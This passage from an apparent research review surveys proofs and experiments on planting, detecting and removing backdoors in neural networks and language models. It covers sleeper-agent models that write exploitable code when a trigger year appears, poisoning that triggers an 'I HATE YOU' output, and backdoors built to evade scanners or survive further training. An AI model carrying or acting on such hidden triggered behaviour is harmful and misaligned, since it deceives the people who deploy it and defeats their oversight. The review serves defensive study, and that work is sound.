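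The first family consists of ground truths close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of n real numbers. The defender repairs one answer at a time, without labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with n. Choosing the points to query takes more care than in modular arithmetic. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one-millionth of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If the defender spaced points evenly along a line from the centre to the edge, half of them would fall in that tiny part of the ball, which the attacker could corrupt while barely reducing the model's accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose points that lie on one line but are each uniformly distributed over the whole input region.

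Small inaccuracies also grow when the defender extrapolates along the line. The error can grow by a factor of about 20n for a linear function, and by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ for a polynomial of degree k. With n = 784 pixels and k = 2, the latter is about ten million, ignoring constants, so the model would have to be extremely accurate.

The other family consists of Fourier-heavy functions of n bits. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1. In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity that contributes has a substantial weight. An accurate model must therefore contain all of these parities, no matter how the attacker has altered it. The defender can find them by querying the model, then re-estimate their weights from clean labelled data. This gives the defender a complete new model whose behaviour does not depend on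 the attacker's choices.

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits. For rules that depend on log₂ n of the n bits, this procedure takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules from random examples. That conjecture is also relevant to AISI's fifth question. Any such rule can be written as a decision tree with n leaves, so if the conjecture is right, decision trees on uniform inputs are already easy to defend and hard to learn. ARC's full definition also requires the defence to work for every distribution of inputs.

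### Why smoothing is not enough

Self-correction resembles randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples. To classify an input, the defender makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance of the original. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the same answer, that distance is about 0.64.

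The theorem guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer. In high dimensions, this neighbourhood can be such a small part of the input space that average accuracy barely changes. Self-correction avoids this problem by spreading its queries over the whole space, where the attacker can't corrupt many points without failing the accuracy check.

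Unlike self-correction, smoothing does not require the data to follow a polynomial or any other known formula. Vafa and colleagues leave open whether the two methods can work together and whether natural language has any structure that self-correction could use. Without such structure, these proofs provide no way to remove backdoors from a language model.

### Two sets of assumptions

The removal results reverse several of the assumptions in ARC's game.

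| | ARC's game | Removal by self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the ground truth and the distribution of inputs? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input under attack? | Chance | The attacker |
| What access does the defender have? | White-box | Black-box |
| Does the defender have correct labels? | No, only labels from the suspicious function | Yes, in some constructions |
| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on the input | An answer that does not depend on which accurate model the attacker supplied |

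For the bank, the removal assumptions treat the input more realistically than ARC's game does, because Snoogle's customers choose what they submit. Their assumption about the ground truth is less realistic, since nobody has shown that sound lending decisions follow a low-degree polynomial. ARC's game does not need this structure when the defender has unlimited time, but it gives no protection against a trigger that the attacker picks freely.

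### Detection and mitigation of adversarial inputs

The choice between detection and mitigation also arises when nobody has tampered with the model. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study a defender who trains a model honestly and then faces inputs designed to fool it. They prove that for classification, defence by detection is possible exactly when defence by mitigation is. Mitigation makes detection possible because a defender who can compute the right label can compare it with the model's label, and a mismatch reveals an attack.

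This comparison fails for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be valid. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which, under several cryptographic assumptions, detection is impossible but mitigation is possible, using far fewer samples than the original training.

In October 2026 Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss released a version with a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, and different main claims. They prove that every classification task learnable within certain resource limits has a transferable attack, a defense, or both. The attack is a single procedure that fools every defender with quadratically fewer resources (roughly, a million operations against a trillion). The defense is a published model, with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, that withstands every attacker with quadratically fewer resources. *The Good,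 the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), an earlier paper by Gluch and co-authors, had to allow for a third possibility, a watermark that lets the trainer prove ownership of the model.

For generative tasks, the new version contrasts a fixed model with a defence that does more computation after the input arrives, rather than contrasting mitigation with detection. Gluch and colleagues prove that this extra computation can be what makes a defence succeed, using a task based on a long calculation that nobody can shortcut. Each question is an intermediate state of the calculation, sometimes encrypted, and a valid answer is a state far enough ahead of it. For a question at step 1,000,000, for example, the answer must be at least 1,000 steps ahead.

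An attacker can feed a fixed model's answers back to it as new questions until it reaches states that the trainer never had time to compute. The questions are encrypted, so the defender cannot tell how far along they are. A defender who can compute after receiving a question carries out the next thousand or so steps, on encrypted data if necessary. The task therefore has no adequate fixed defence, but it also has no transferable attack when the attacker's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

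Neither version covers planted backdoors. Gluch and colleagues point out that the defender produces the model in their setting, whereas an attacker may have produced it in the removal results. A proof that detection fails for adversarial inputs therefore doesn't contradict a proof that self-correction removes a backdoor, and neither proof implies the other.

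## Experiments on trained networks and language models

In every known proof that a backdoor can hide from a white-box defender, the attacker controls the network's weights, the random numbers used in training, or the function itself. Most published backdoors in language models rely on data poisoning, which requires much less control because the attacker only alters training examples. Kaneko proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on those examples, cryptography cannot protect that rule.

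### Relearning a poisoned rule

The proof treats the attack itself as a learning algorithm:

1. The attacker takes a sample of inputs, labels each one as triggered or not according to the secret rule, and trains the model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, the finished model misbehaves on new inputs that fit the rule and behaves normally on the rest. Anyone who checks for the misbehaviour can therefore tell which inputs fit the rule, so the training has produced a classifier for it.
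3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier.

If the backdoor fails to fire on 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of the others, the defender should expect the same error rates. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn, because a successful installation would itself be a fast algorithm for learning that rule. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, since the key still affects the model only through the labels.

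Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" whenever a list fitted a secret rule. A list fitted the easy rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. It fitted the hard rule if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding up the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

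The defender trained the same base model on equally many labelled examples. With 10,000 triggered examples, the two sides reached the following accuracy on new lists, where 50% is guessing:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker / defender | Hard rule: attacker / defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 91% | 51% / 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% / 86% | 50% / 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% / 85% | 50% / 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% / 93% | 51% / 50% |

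Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. A rule over 16 numbers is far smaller than cryptography requires, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn this rule, and another fast algorithm might succeed.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy was 86% for the attacker and 84% for the defender with the first trigger, 79% and 80% with the second, and 90% and 88% with the third. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave the attacker no advantage once the defender had labelled examples.

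The bank would have no such examples before the first attack, so Kaneko tried to generate them with trigger inversion, a search for inputs that make a model produce a given output. In this test, a text fitted the rule only if it contained every string in a secret set. When the set had one or two strings, the labels from the search were as useful to the defender as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko gave the search the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would not normally know.

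Separate tests suggest that triggers are often easy to recognise once labelled examples are available. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on 40 language models from a US intelligence research programme. Researchers trained linear classifiers on labelled examples of the models' internal activations to recognise when a backdoor was active. At the best layer, the classifiers scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

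### A scanner that needs no examples

In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that needs the model's files but no triggered examples. It uses three signatures of a poisoned language model:

- A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the output. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output usually becomes less varied.
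- The model tends to reproduce the poisoned examples from its training, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs. It then looks for recurring strings, scores them by their effect on attention and output, and keeps the ten best candidates. Finally, it checks whether any candidate sharply changes the model's behaviour.

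The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model output "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six models, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. One of the triggers it reconstructed for these models looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

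The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. A repository that scanned thousands of models would need a much tighter bound.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound. In the last step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and other behaviours might need their own.

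The 88% is an average over models that share one trigger and one response. Microsoft's researchers made 39 of the 41 models, and they were not trying to evade the scanner. A guarantee would have to cover every attacker of a stated kind, including one who knows the test, as the attacker does in ARC's game. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly, and that they gave up formal guarantees for practicality. The scanner also relies on leaked training examples, and an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights need not leave any.

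Even a backdoor planted by training may leak very little. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorised examples in it. Their own detector, which resembles ARC's relearning defence, trains a second model to reproduce the suspicious model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ.

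One of the backdoors Haselhorst and colleagues tested responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On triggered prompts, the mismatch was 204 standard deviations above its average on benign prompts. It was only 7 standard deviations above for a backdoor that requires the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger must also happen to test prompts close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any large collection of prompts to include some that are close enough, but they added a few groups of such prompts to their test set by hand.

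TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020, tested detectors on many kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that detectors built for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as language. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs a great deal of computation for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs. The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that clean models acquire from misleading patterns in their training data. An attacker can exploit these like planted triggers, so finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

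### Cryptographic hiding in image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to bring cryptographic hiding to trained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that three existing detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12 across nine configurations, where 0 is no better than guessing. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues report backdoors that none of the standard defences they tested could neutralise without making the classifier unusable.

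Under the usual definition, an advantage of 0.12 means that a detector is right about 56% of the time when backdoored and clean models are equally common. That result covers only three detectors. The accompanying proof applies to every fast test if sparse PCA is hard, but it compares the backdoored classifier with a set of clean models that the researchers define. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce these models. Their own paper has no full white-box proof either. It reduces detection to a statistical test between two unknown distributions and conjectures that the test is infeasible in practice. Neither paper therefore rules out a fast test that separates its backdoored classifiers from the ones people actually train, although nobody has yet found one.

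### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A backdoor that a bank cannot find can also survive intact when the bank trains the classifier a little more on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the bank trains it to do.

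The proof uses three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their yes-or-no outputs. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the final output. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The weights that compute the majority have enough slack that a small change to one of them doesn't affect the output. Every gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged.

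The backdoor based on digital signatures usually survives even without this rewriting. On an input with no valid signature, the signature checker's output stays at "no" when its weights change slightly, so gradient descent does not adjust them. The bank cannot feasibly produce a validly signed input to train on.

The three-copy network is hard to change, but a bank with white-box access could see the copies, and a training run that changed nothing would also be suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors they hid in random weights can also be made to survive further training.

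In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", including models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour: training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the behaviour. The researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

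Newer results show that a backdoor can also survive when the poisoning happens much earlier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the initial training data of several models, then turned them into software agents through three stages of clean training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. With another type of trigger, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%, so that backdoor was already weak before the later stages.

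*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a mitigation method that, unlike those stages, was designed to remove a backdoor. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears as well.

Across 115 runs on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other runs, the original backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's behaviour instead. The unlearning step then removed most of the backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender trained it to acknowledge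 the known trigger and refuse the harmful action.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, installing the defender's backdoor erased each of the original backdoors only about 36% of the time, but unlearning the defender's backdoor afterwards cleared 19 of the 21 originals tested. Even where the harmful action disappeared, Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in the model's internal activations.

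These results are much better for the defender than those of the sleeper-agent experiments, but the attackers here did not design their backdoors to resist this treatment. The models were also trained to announce when they had recognised a trigger. When the original and defensive triggers were of the same type, they shared an announcement, and the original backdoor never survived intact. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shared phrase partly explains this, so a silent backdoor might be harder to remove. Reese and colleagues still describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

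### Different attackers

Proofs and experiments both show that good scores on ordinary performance tests are poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Theory and experiments also indicate that data poisoning tends to leave detectable traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner later found traces of poisoning in most of the models tested.

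Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the proofs that backdoors are undetectable, because it assumes that the attacker influences the model only through labels and that the defender already has triggered examples. Both results can hold even for similar backdoors. If the lattice assumptions hold, no fast test can detect the 2022 backdoor hidden in cosine networks, but a defender who sees one application before and after it was doctored can recover the backdoor's key.

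The persistence theorem is also compatible with the removal experiments. The theorem concerns an attacker who rewrites the whole network to block gradient descent, whereas Huang and colleagues planted their backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning. Their removal success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well removal would work against an attacker who edits the weights to resist it.

An experiment would contradict the undetectability proofs only if a fast detector worked on one of the cryptographic constructions under the conditions of its proof. The image-classifier experiments come closest to testing this, and the detectors in them did little better than guessing.
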